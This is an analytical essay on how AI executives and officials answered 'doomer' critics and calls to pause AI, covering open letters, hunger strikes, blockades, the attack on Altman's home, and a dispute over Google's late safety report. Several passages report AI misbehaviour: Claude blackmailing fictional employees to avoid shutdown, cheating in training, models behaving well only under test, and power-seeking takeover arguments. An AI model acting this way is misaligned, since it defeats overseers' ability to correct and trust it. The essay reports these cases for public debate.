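
| Speaker | Date | Words | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2025 | Some doomers' arguments are "nonsense" | People who say nobody can build AI safely |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | "Avoid doomerism" | Unnamed voices of 2023 and 2024 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | December 2025 | "not a long-term jobs doomer" | Himself |
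| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2026 | Accused a rival of marketing by fear | Anthropic |
| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | April 2026 | Doomers have a "dark view of humanity" | One "extreme" in the debate |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Early 2026 | "doomer narrative" | Unnamed "very well-respected people" |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | July 2026 | "complete nonsense" | Predictions of extinction and mass job losses |
| David Sacks, White House | 2025 | "The Doomer narratives were wrong" | Predictions of imminent AGI |
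| David Sacks, White House | October 2025 | "fear-mongering" | Anthropic |
| Sriram Krishnan, White House | 2025 | "a distraction and harmful" | The idea of imminent AGI |

The best-known attacks, by Sacks and Huang, came from outside the frontier companies, although Nvidia supplies chips to several of them. Meta is the main exception. Mark Zuckerberg said in a 2016 interview that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Yann LeCun, as Meta's chief AI scientist, was one of the loudest in claiming that AI executives were spreading fear to capture regulators.

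Many of the attacks targeted Anthropic, which has never called for a permanent halt. Sacks and Altman named the company. Huang named nobody in early 2026, but TechSpot thought he was referring partly to Amodei. Huang had said the previous June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. According to CTV News, other industry figures have long regarded Amodei as a doomer. None of the remarks in the table mentions PauseAI, MIRI or any other group that wants a halt, and only Amodei's remarks are clearly about people whose views would support a halt.

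The label "doomer" makes it easy to confuse a company that wants transparency laws with groups that would shut it down. Simpson and colleagues thought this kind of confusion could hurt moderates.

### Whether the label comes with an argument

After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, White House advisers Sacks and Krishnan said that predictions of imminent AGI had turned out wrong. People could at least check that claim, but it only answers an argument about timing. Someone can expect AGI to take 15 more years and still doubt that anyone will know how to control it. One disappointing model is also weak evidence about the next few.

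Altman's complaint about Anthropic also concerned a particular claim. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said was better than people at breaking into computer systems, and governments around the world expressed alarm. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman was unconvinced. A company that sells a model has a reason to exaggerate its power, but three months later two of OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, which made it harder to dismiss fears about AI hacking as a sales technique.

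Lehane used "doomer" for one end of a spectrum. At the other end, he told the San Francisco Standard, were people who expected everyone to live in beachside homes and paint watercolours. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, quotes him as saying that doomers had a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". That misdescribes their argument, which is mainly about whether people can control a machine more capable than they are and doesn't require a low opinion of humanity.

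Lehane had two better points. The first was that some extreme predictions had not come true. Angelo cites a study of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations. The second was that irresponsible talk had "consequences". A week earlier, a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and authorities found a manifesto of his that warned of human extinction. The attack is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are true.

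Journalists replied that the executives had started the alarm themselves. Gizmodo recalled them testifying to Congress about the dangers of AI while selling it to the government, and complained that they were now telling everyone else to calm down. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had blamed Altman and his peers for overhyping AI while frightening people about their economic future. The executives' earlier warnings could be true even if the executives were hypocritical, but those warnings make it hard for OpenAI to blame public fear on the doomers alone.

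### Huang's argument about investment

On the No Priors podcast in early 2026, Huang claimed that 90% of the messaging about AI was pessimistic and that this was "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer".

The idea that warnings about AI can make it more dangerous is partly reasonable. Making AI safe partly means making it work better, since a model that follows instructions reliably and makes fewer mistakes is safer for many purposes. Those improvements take money, so they come later if warnings frighten investors and customers away.

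But investors do not seem to have been frightened. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October 2025 that the frontier companies had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure for training AI and would spend hundreds of billions the next. Anthropic's valuation grew more than sixfold in a year when, by Amodei's account, it kept speaking up for regulation. In the remarks quoted by TechSpot and in Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*, Huang doesn't name any safety project that lost its funding.

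Huang also treated investment in safer AI and investment in more productive AI as the same thing. Much of the money makes models more capable, which the people he was criticising see as the source of the danger. Someone who wants a halt would be pleased to scare off that money. His argument can persuade only people who already believe that AI gets safer overall as it gets more powerful.

His May 2026 argument about jobs was more precise. He told Channel News Asia that AI had become useful only about six months earlier, so companies that blamed it for layoffs two years ago could not be right. This is a good reply to those companies, but it doesn't address Amodei's earlier prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

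In July, Huang told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" and "science fiction". Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reports that he thought scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He gave no reason to think extinction was impossible. Six months earlier, he had conceded that dismissing either side entirely was "too simplistic".

Huang also called the intentions of executives who ask for regulation "deeply conflicted" because they were advocating for their own companies. He has a conflict of interest too, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic wants tighter controls on exporting them to China. In September he said no new laws were needed, at the same conference where Altman said the world was right to be afraid, according to 444's *Az OpenAI vezetője szerint igazuk van azoknak, akik félnek a mesterséges intelligenciától* (2026).

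### Clark's speech and the charge of regulatory capture

The sharpest attack on Anthropic followed a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), that Clark gave at a conference in Berkeley and published on 13 October 2025. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, Clark said, find "a real and mysterious creature". He said he was optimistic about how far the technology would go and about the chances of controlling it, but also "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems were beginning to help build their successors.

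Sacks answered on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry or company gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Nvidia had made a similar charge that summer, saying that Amodei was lobbying for regulatory capture against open-source AI.

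The charge is right only if Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors more than itself and exaggerates the danger to get them. The evidence for the first part is mixed. Anthropic helped shape SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, and it already published much of what those laws require, so complying would cost it relatively little. The chip controls it supports would hold back Chinese competitors. But the two state laws exempt smaller companies, an exemption Amodei says Anthropic pushed for, so they are poor examples of rules that crush startups. "Principally responsible" is also an overstatement, since Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and Alex Bores led the work on the RAISE Act.

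The evidence for the second part is weaker. Clark and Amodei wrote about the same problem in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist. They described an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. The boat went in circles instead of finishing the race, hitting the same targets for points and repeatedly catching fire. Clark told this story in the speech as an early example of a system pursuing the goal it was given rather than the one its designers intended.

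He did make himself an easy target by saying of AI, "I am sure it is coming to life", though he explained elsewhere that his policy ideas didn't depend on whether AI was conscious. Those ideas were milder than his language. He wanted companies to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and the wider public, and he wanted the public to force companies to share data about jobs, mental health and misaligned AI. Sacks did not address any of this in his post.

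Anthropic responded by stressing how much it agreed with the government. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder. The following week Amodei promised to keep "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", as quoted by Market Briefs. Neither withdrew the warnings, and in January Amodei was still defending state laws and the chip controls.

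### Amodei's two extremes

Amodei dislikes being called a doomer but has used the word himself. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said on a podcast on 30 July 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that Amodei traced his anger to his father's death in 2006 from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% over the next three or four years. Amodei said this had taught him how urgent scientific progress was, and that he appreciated AI's benefits better than many self-described optimists. In the same interview he called the argument that nobody can build AI safely "intellectually and morally unserious".

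Six months later, Amodei defined "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words, as the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, as a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the "least sensible voices" had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without enough evidence. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable. He didn't name these people, so readers can't check whether the description fits them. Clark's talk of a creature in the dark, three months before the essay, comes close to the language Amodei criticized.

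His explanation of the backlash is also incomplete. Later in the essay he writes that even the simplest rules are hard to enact because AI is worth trillions of dollars a year. If money has that much influence, politicians might have resisted regulation no matter how soberly safety advocates had spoken.

Unlike the other people in the table, Amodei set out the pessimists' argument at length before rejecting it. In his account of it, an AI system trained on many tasks learns to seek power in general, because gaining power helps with most of them. The system then seeks power in the real world and eventually takes control from humans.

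Amodei thinks people who argue this mistake a conceptual argument for proof. The argument assumes that an AI system consistently pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically more complicated. Models learn a range of humanlike personas from their training text, and later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than create a new goal.

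Amodei also rejects the opposite view, that an AI system trained to follow instructions could never do anything dangerous unprompted. He says in a footnote that he understands this to be LeCun's view. In experiments, Claude blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. In another case, it cheated during training after being told not to, seemed to conclude that it was a "bad person" and behaved destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks some strange behaviours will be persistent and destructive, so misalignment is a real risk but not a certainty.

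Not all safety advocates took offence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay good in many respects and "a mild positive update on Anthropic", though he also saw major problems.

### OpenAI's version of the middle

OpenAI's leaders have described the middle ground differently. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Altman wrote after the April 2026 attack on his home that fear of AI was "justified" and that he welcomed good-faith criticism, but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric". This was more generous to critics than Lehane's account of the doomers that month.

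By August, Altman was blaming the industry, telling the podcaster David Senra that AI companies had spent years talking about extinction and lost jobs without explaining the benefits or how to reduce the harms. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that he parodied the industry's message as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". Many listeners thought he meant Anthropic. TechSpot reported that he also called the message an "anti-human" sales pitch, in which a few companies would control AI and people would get safety and abundance in return. But he thought some public scepticism of rapid change was healthy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026).

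In TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, OpenAI's Sam Altman describes a different pair of extremes, both ways AI could go badly wrong: humanity could lose control to the machines, or one person, company or country could become far too powerful. He prefers several competing AI projects to guard against the second. But competition may make the first more likely. Amodei writes in his essay that the commercial race makes it harder to concentrate on keeping AI under control.

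Altman was most explicit about the trade-off in October. He told Politico that OpenAI differed from "some of the stricter" AI safety people because it thought the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits. This was one reason he favoured lighter regulation, since he expected society to become more resilient as it dealt with the problems. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane': Sam Altman Sparks Horror* (2026) collects the angry replies. In the most useful one, the pollster Adam Carlson objected that Altman had not said which bad things he meant. People accept car accidents and fraud because they want cars and banks. But they can't become more resilient after an extinction, and Altman himself has said that humanity might not be able to regain control once it loses it.

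Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has claimed similar ground with less quarrelling, usually by calling himself a cautious optimist.

### Whether the middle position answers the case for halting

Amodei's middle position rules out more than its tone suggests. He supports transparency laws, chip export controls and "limited rules" that could become stricter if better evidence of danger appears. He opposes bans on data centres and wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". Lehane's position allows less regulation. Axios (2026) reported in May that he thought AI companies needed light regulation and government contracts, and that managing the relationship might take a new kind of public-private hybrid. Clark asked the public to force companies to monitor and disclose things, but none of his examples addresses the objection that a company shouldn't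 build the technology at all.

Most uses of "doomer" therefore don't answer the case for halting, and Amodei's rebuttal of inevitable doom answers only part of it. A person can support a halt without believing that disaster is certain, if they think the chance is substantial and that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably safe. Amodei accepts something close to both claims. He describes training as "more an art than a science" and writes of a "recipe for existential danger".

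His main objection to a halt was that it wouldn't work. He argued that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company stopped, others would build it almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no meaningful way to enforce an agreement with them. A month later, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

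Amodei's objection is serious when applied to a company or country stopping alone, but weaker against the treaty that MIRI and PauseAI want, because they propose to build the enforcement he says is missing. His own plan is to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them, which he thinks could slow them down for a few years. If chips are scarce enough for that to work, counting them could also help verify a treaty. But a treaty would need China's consent, which export controls don't. Amodei may be right that a treaty would fail, but he gives it only a paragraph, and by September he was calling for a slower pace himself.

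Another weakness in his demand for stronger evidence is that the evidence might not arrive in time. He wants signs of "imminent, concrete danger" before supporting much tougher action, yet he also warns that models can recognise tests and behave well during them, and that some flaws may become evident only when it is too late. He doesn't say what finding would persuade him that development should stop.

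### Whether the middle view is sincere

There is a real position between certain doom and no danger. Someone can think that AI might cause a catastrophe, that it might also cure diseases, and that a halt is either impossible or too harmful. The death of Amodei's father helps to explain why he sees delay as harmful. If AI could bring a cure forward by four years, a four-year pause would also kill people. Advocates of a halt have to argue that the risk outweighs this loss, not just that Amodei is reckless.

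Calling a position the middle does not make it more likely to be right, because whether it is in the middle depends on which extremes the speaker chooses. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Compared with that view, Amodei looks like an alarmist. The journalist Karen Hao rejects the usual spectrum because she thinks both sides present AI as inevitable and fit for a tiny group to control, as Brinkhof reports in *The boomer-doomer divide within OpenAI, explained by Karen Hao*. Her criticism fits the factions inside AI companies, and Amodei does call the creation of powerful AI probably inevitable, but it doesn't fit people who want governments to ban powerful AI.

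The companies' leaders probably believe much of what they say about risk. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Clark and Amodei were worrying about badly specified goals years before they had a product to sell. Huang and Zuckerberg dismissed talk of catastrophe, though they would have had reason to join in if it were simply good for business.

But a company can sincerely believe in the middle ground and still find it convenient, since each company's version allows it to keep building frontier models. Quartz took Amodei's essay to mean that nobody inside the race could be trusted to slow it down, which would apply to Anthropic too. Amodei said many people had warned him that speaking out against government policy could bring unfavourable treatment. Speaking out despite those warnings suggests conviction, though the sixfold rise in Anthropic's valuation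 means his candour had not yet done the company much harm.

Both Altman and Amodei had softened their warnings about jobs by late May 2026, when investors were expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public. CTV News notes that the share sales would need broad support from investors. Altman gave a different reason, which outsiders can check: AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. He was "delighted to be wrong" (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*).

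## Petitions, hunger strikes and blockades: responses to demands to stop

Since 2023, people have written open letters, gone on hunger strike and blocked the companies' doors to ask them to stop. The companies' main argument against stopping, which Amodei gave in January 2026, is that if one company stops, others will carry on and take the lead, but many of these critics never asked one company to stop alone.

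### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In a March 2023 open letter, reposted in *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted all key developers to take part, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause. In its published answers to questions about the letter, FLI added that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

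Altman replied on 13 April by video at an MIT event. He agreed with parts of the letter but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). He also denied an earlier version's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and said the company wouldn't for some time.

His criticism of the wording was fair. FLI's letter set the limit at systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but its answers to questions said "larger". A smaller model can be more capable, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so a rival couldn't have known whether its next model exceeded the limit. But FLI could have fixed that with a better definition. And if OpenAI really had no plans to train GPT-5 for some time, promising to wait six months would have delayed it very little. The promise would probably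 have hurt OpenAI more by weakening its lead, because the letter let other labs keep training until they caught up with GPT-4.

MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) reported in September that no pause had happened.

In between, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that many of the leading signatories had not signed the earlier letter, and that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the text Altman had criticised.

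A company that signed the March letter and kept to it would have had to delay its next big training run, and outsiders could have accused it of breaking its word if it released a stronger model too soon. The May statement didn't require signatories to do anything, and the companies went on training. That difference explains Altman's decision to sign only the May statement better than his complaint that the letter lacked nuance does. Signing later caused minor trouble for the signatories, because protesters could quote the statement back at them.

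The pause letter influenced activists more than companies. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and got the idea for its name from the letter. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that FLI is now the group's largest single funder.

### The call for a prohibition

FLI's next big statement, in October 2025, was shorter and more drastic. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks) until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international ban.

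A company that signed the October statement would have had to change little at first but a great deal later. The statement set no limit in terms of any existing model, so a signatory could have kept training as before and argued that its systems were nowhere near superintelligence. But the company would have promised to give up the goal that some of these companies openly pursue. The statement also had the weakness Altman found in the first letter, since nobody can say exactly which training run would cross the line.

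In his January 2026 essay, Amodei doubted both that training reliably produces power-seeking machines and that anyone could enforce a ban. Only the first doubt bears on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger. If they are, the difficulty of enforcing a ban is a reason to start working on enforcement.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

In early September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of StopAI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He demanded that Anthropic's managers, directors and employees "immediately stop their reckless actions" and work to repair the harm they had done (San Francisco Standard, 2025). He also delivered a letter to Amodei. About a week in, he was living on water, electrolytes and multivitamins and said he would continue until the company responded, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic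 and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started a second hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London on 5 September. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he said he wanted everyone at the company to do everything in their power "to stop the race", a demand nearly as broad as Reichstadter's. He asked Hassabis for something narrower, a public commitment to release no new frontier models if rival labs made the same commitment.

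Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam and joined Trazzi on the third day, Dazed reports. In a statement, Sheremet pointed out that Hassabis had signed the 2023 warning about extinction risk from AI.

Neither company responded immediately, according to Particle.news. Reichstadter had tied the end of his strike to a response from Anthropic, which made any reply awkward. A polite refusal would have looked callous, and a meeting might have encouraged others to go on hunger strike. Trazzi's request was easier to answer, because accepting it would have committed Hassabis to stopping work only if his competitors stopped too.

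### Hassabis in Davos

Four months later, Hassabis said something close to what Trazzi had wanted. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He answered, "I think so." *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. Hassabis added that he had always dreamed of the developers collaborating scientifically as artificial general intelligence came close.

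He said he would speak up for a pause if everyone else had already agreed to one, which is less than a commitment. If a single company in China or California held out, he would be free to carry on. He also promised nothing on behalf of Google DeepMind.

There is little reason to credit the hunger strikers for Hassabis's answer. Chang did not mention them in her question, and Hassabis presented his answer as a view he had already put on record. He had reasoned similarly in February 2025, seven months before Trazzi's strike, when he said that rules for AI had "to be international" because nations would otherwise compete, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). The strikers may still have made the question more familiar to journalists.

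Hassabis's next public step was to propose a US-led global AI watchdog in July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had spent months building support for it among officials and other lab leaders.

### Halting alone and halting together

The argument about losing the lead works against some of these demands and misses others.

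| Demand | Who would have to stop | Does the argument against a lone halt answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's letter, March 2023 | All AI labs, for at least six months | Only if some labs refuse |
| Reichstadter, September 2025 | Anthropic, immediately | Yes |
| Trazzi, September 2025 | Google DeepMind, if its rivals promise the same | No |
| FLI's statement, October 2025 | Everyone, until the conditions are met | No |
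| StopAI | Everyone, permanently | No |

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it argued that stopping alone might make the world less safe. Reichstadter could still reply that a company shouldn't do something it considers gravely dangerous just because others will. Better evidence about Anthropic's competitors would not end the disagreement, because his objection is about what Anthropic is responsible for, whatever would happen if it stopped.

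To reject the other demands, the companies also have to argue that a general halt can't be agreed or enforced. They may well be right, since FLI's letter failed partly because no lab had any assurance that the others would comply. But a company that believes this can still promise to stop if the rest do, and it would lose little by promising if they refused. If no company makes that promise, each can keep citing the others as its reason to continue.

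A company might hesitate to make even a conditional promise. Competitors who agree to hold back products may face antitrust problems, and investors would dislike hearing that the company might stop. A rival could also agree and then cheat, and how easily outsiders could detect this depends on the demand. Trazzi's version would be fairly easy to check because outsiders can see when a company releases a model. But it would let companies keep building stronger models and using them internally, which could create some of the worst dangers he was worried about. FLI's 2023 letter called for a pause in training, which would address the danger more directly but be much harder for outsiders to observe.

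PauseAI favors a global agreement with monitoring as a way to solve this problem. The companies can reasonably say that they haven't created such a system because only governments could, but they should still say whether they would want one.

### StopAI's blockades and the lockdown at OpenAI

Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded StopAI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, and they wanted civil disobedience that would involve breaking the law. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman. StopAI wants a "permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

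In February 2025, supporters of the group chained themselves to the doors of OpenAI's office in San Francisco's Mission Bay district, and police arrested several of them, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Office After Activist Threat Raises Alarm*. A judge barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after one of his arrests, and in early December he went to the county jail for allegedly violating that order.

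In November, someone working for the defence handed Altman a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The subpoena called him as a witness in the defendants' criminal case, Wilkins writes in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*. OpenAI had spent that autumn defending subpoenas it had sent to nonprofits.

The police and the courts mostly handled StopAI's dispute with OpenAI. The arrests burdened critics, but it would be misleading to equate them with the subpoenas to Encode or The Midas Project, because almost any business would want people removed if they chained themselves to its doors, whatever they believed. The blockades also made it easy for OpenAI to avoid debating a ban, since it could respond by having the doorway cleared.

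On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. A member of its communications team wrote on Slack that someone from StopAI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" (Wired, quoted in Jacobine, 2025, *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*). According to Goldman, callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people".

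StopAI publicly named Kirchner the next day. It said that earlier in the week he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The member feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Kirchner had announced early on the 21st that he was no longer part of StopAI. He was still missing in April 2026.

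Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* presented the episode as a case of abstract fears turning into threats against real people. Kirchner's intentions remain unknown, and StopAI's account of the assault gives only one side of a dispute that was also about money. But the group warned the public that Kirchner, its co-founder, might be dangerous, even though this was bound to damage its campaign.

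### The attack on Altman's home

Federal prosecutors say that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before dawn on 10 April 2026. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Guards confronted him there, and nobody was hurt. When police arrested him, he had a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document about humanity's "impending extinction". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that he had written about planning to kill Altman and appeared to have listed the names of other AI chief executives.

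The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home has pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. His lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. In July she told reporters that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

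Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's property, and police arrested two more people. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the shooting was related to Altman, and OpenAI said it was unrelated, according to Platformer. The shooting is therefore weak evidence of a campaign against AI executives. A shooting in Indianapolis a few days before the firebombing was more clearly connected to AI, though not to a company leader. Someone fired 13 rounds at the home of a city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers".

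### Blame for the violence

An OpenAI spokesperson condemned violence against anyone, regardless of their employer or which side they took, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI's leaders were quicker than the spokesperson to assign blame.

In a blog post on the day of the attack, Altman connected it to a critical New Yorker profile of him, which he called "incendiary", and said he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*. A week later, Lehane blamed doomers, though Angelo reports that he also thought AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI. In another interview that month, Altman said that neither "doomerism" from other labs nor the way Anthropic talked about OpenAI had helped, according to Index.vn's *Sam Altman criticizes Anthropic's Claude Mythos marketing as fear-based*.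 At the White House, Sriram Krishnan said the doomers should consider "what they have helped incite".

Neither a profile questioning Altman's honesty nor a competitor's marketing is likely to explain a document about extinction. Warnings of extinction are a more likely explanation, and if they can push a disturbed person towards violence, they can do so regardless of who wrote them. Such warnings did not come only from people who want a halt. As Platformer recalled that week, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

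PauseAI and StopAI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. He had been on PauseAI's public Discord chat server for about two years and had posted 34 messages. One from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore complained that people were smearing her American group, which has always prohibited violence, and said it organises on channels separate from that server.

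Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of both groups, didn't think this settled the matter. She told Goldman that when people such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. She said that young and anxious followers could become radicalised without any explicit call for violence, and that the lockdown in November had been a warning.

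Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, and some people in AI safety accept part of it. Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He rejected the idea that the AI safety community was to blame, but agreed that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and called for an active effort to prevent that. Weiss-Blatt's evidence, however, is two cases, one involving a man who has disappeared and the other a man whose lawyer says he was psychotic. They can't show how often warnings of catastrophe lead to violence, or whether softer warnings would have made any difference to either man.

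Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was too easy to lump campaigners for regulation or a pause together with people who want to destroy technology by force. He argued that companies and governments should engage with the campaigners because ignoring their concerns can feed resentment. In his account, the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about how machines were changing their work.

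In a LessWrong discussion of the post *Only law can prevent extinction*, one commenter described the reasoning an attacker might use as the belief that removing Altman would buy time because he helps to drive the race, and called this "an impoverished mental model". The companies' argument against halting alone also undercuts that belief, because if OpenAI's competitors would carry on after OpenAI stopped, they would also carry on after an attack on its chief executive.

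StopAI came closest to hearing about violence in advance. The suspect joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says someone told him firmly that it would, and he then stopped posting. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but it also led him to take the question elsewhere. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's five leaders, told Goldman that the attack had made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

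## Requests for safety reports from groups that want a halt

Groups that want AI development stopped have sometimes asked companies for much less. In 2025 PauseAI campaigned for Google to publish its safety tests on time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the 2023 pause letter, regularly sends companies a questionnaire about their safety practices. Companies that reject halt demands because of who makes them would probably have ignored these requests too, while companies that object only to halting would probably have treated them like requests from anyone else.

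### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google hadn't published one because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the full launch. She also described such releases as limited, but TIME reports that a few days earlier Google had offered the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

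Journalists and policy experts complained first. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote on 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that Google appeared to have broken promises made at the White House, through the G7 and at a summit in Seoul. In the most specific of these, the White House pledge of July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every major public release more powerful than existing models. A Google DeepMind spokesperson had said on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", but did not say whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

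The first card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. The tests found that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. Google mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. It published a longer technical report by late June.

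According to TIME, OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by late August. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group concentrated on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. This reason differs from Mena and Waeger's theory, which predicts that radical groups will choose the company with the best reputation.

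### What Google promised in Seoul

PauseAI based its complaint on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary agreement that Google and other companies joined in May 2024. AGORA reproduces the text under the same title. In paragraph I, the companies agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing those risks. Neither paragraph sets a deadline for publishing a report.

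PauseAI's briefing *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* partly allows for this. It accuses Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I and explicitly violating paragraph VIII by not saying whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked.

The charge under paragraph VIII is the stronger of the two, because a company that has promised to explain something shouldn't refuse to answer a direct question about it. But the paragraph doesn't require an explanation for each model, so Google could argue that a general description of its testing was enough. Google also didn't specifically promise to let the British government test its models. The agreement refers to a company's "home government", which for Google is the American one.

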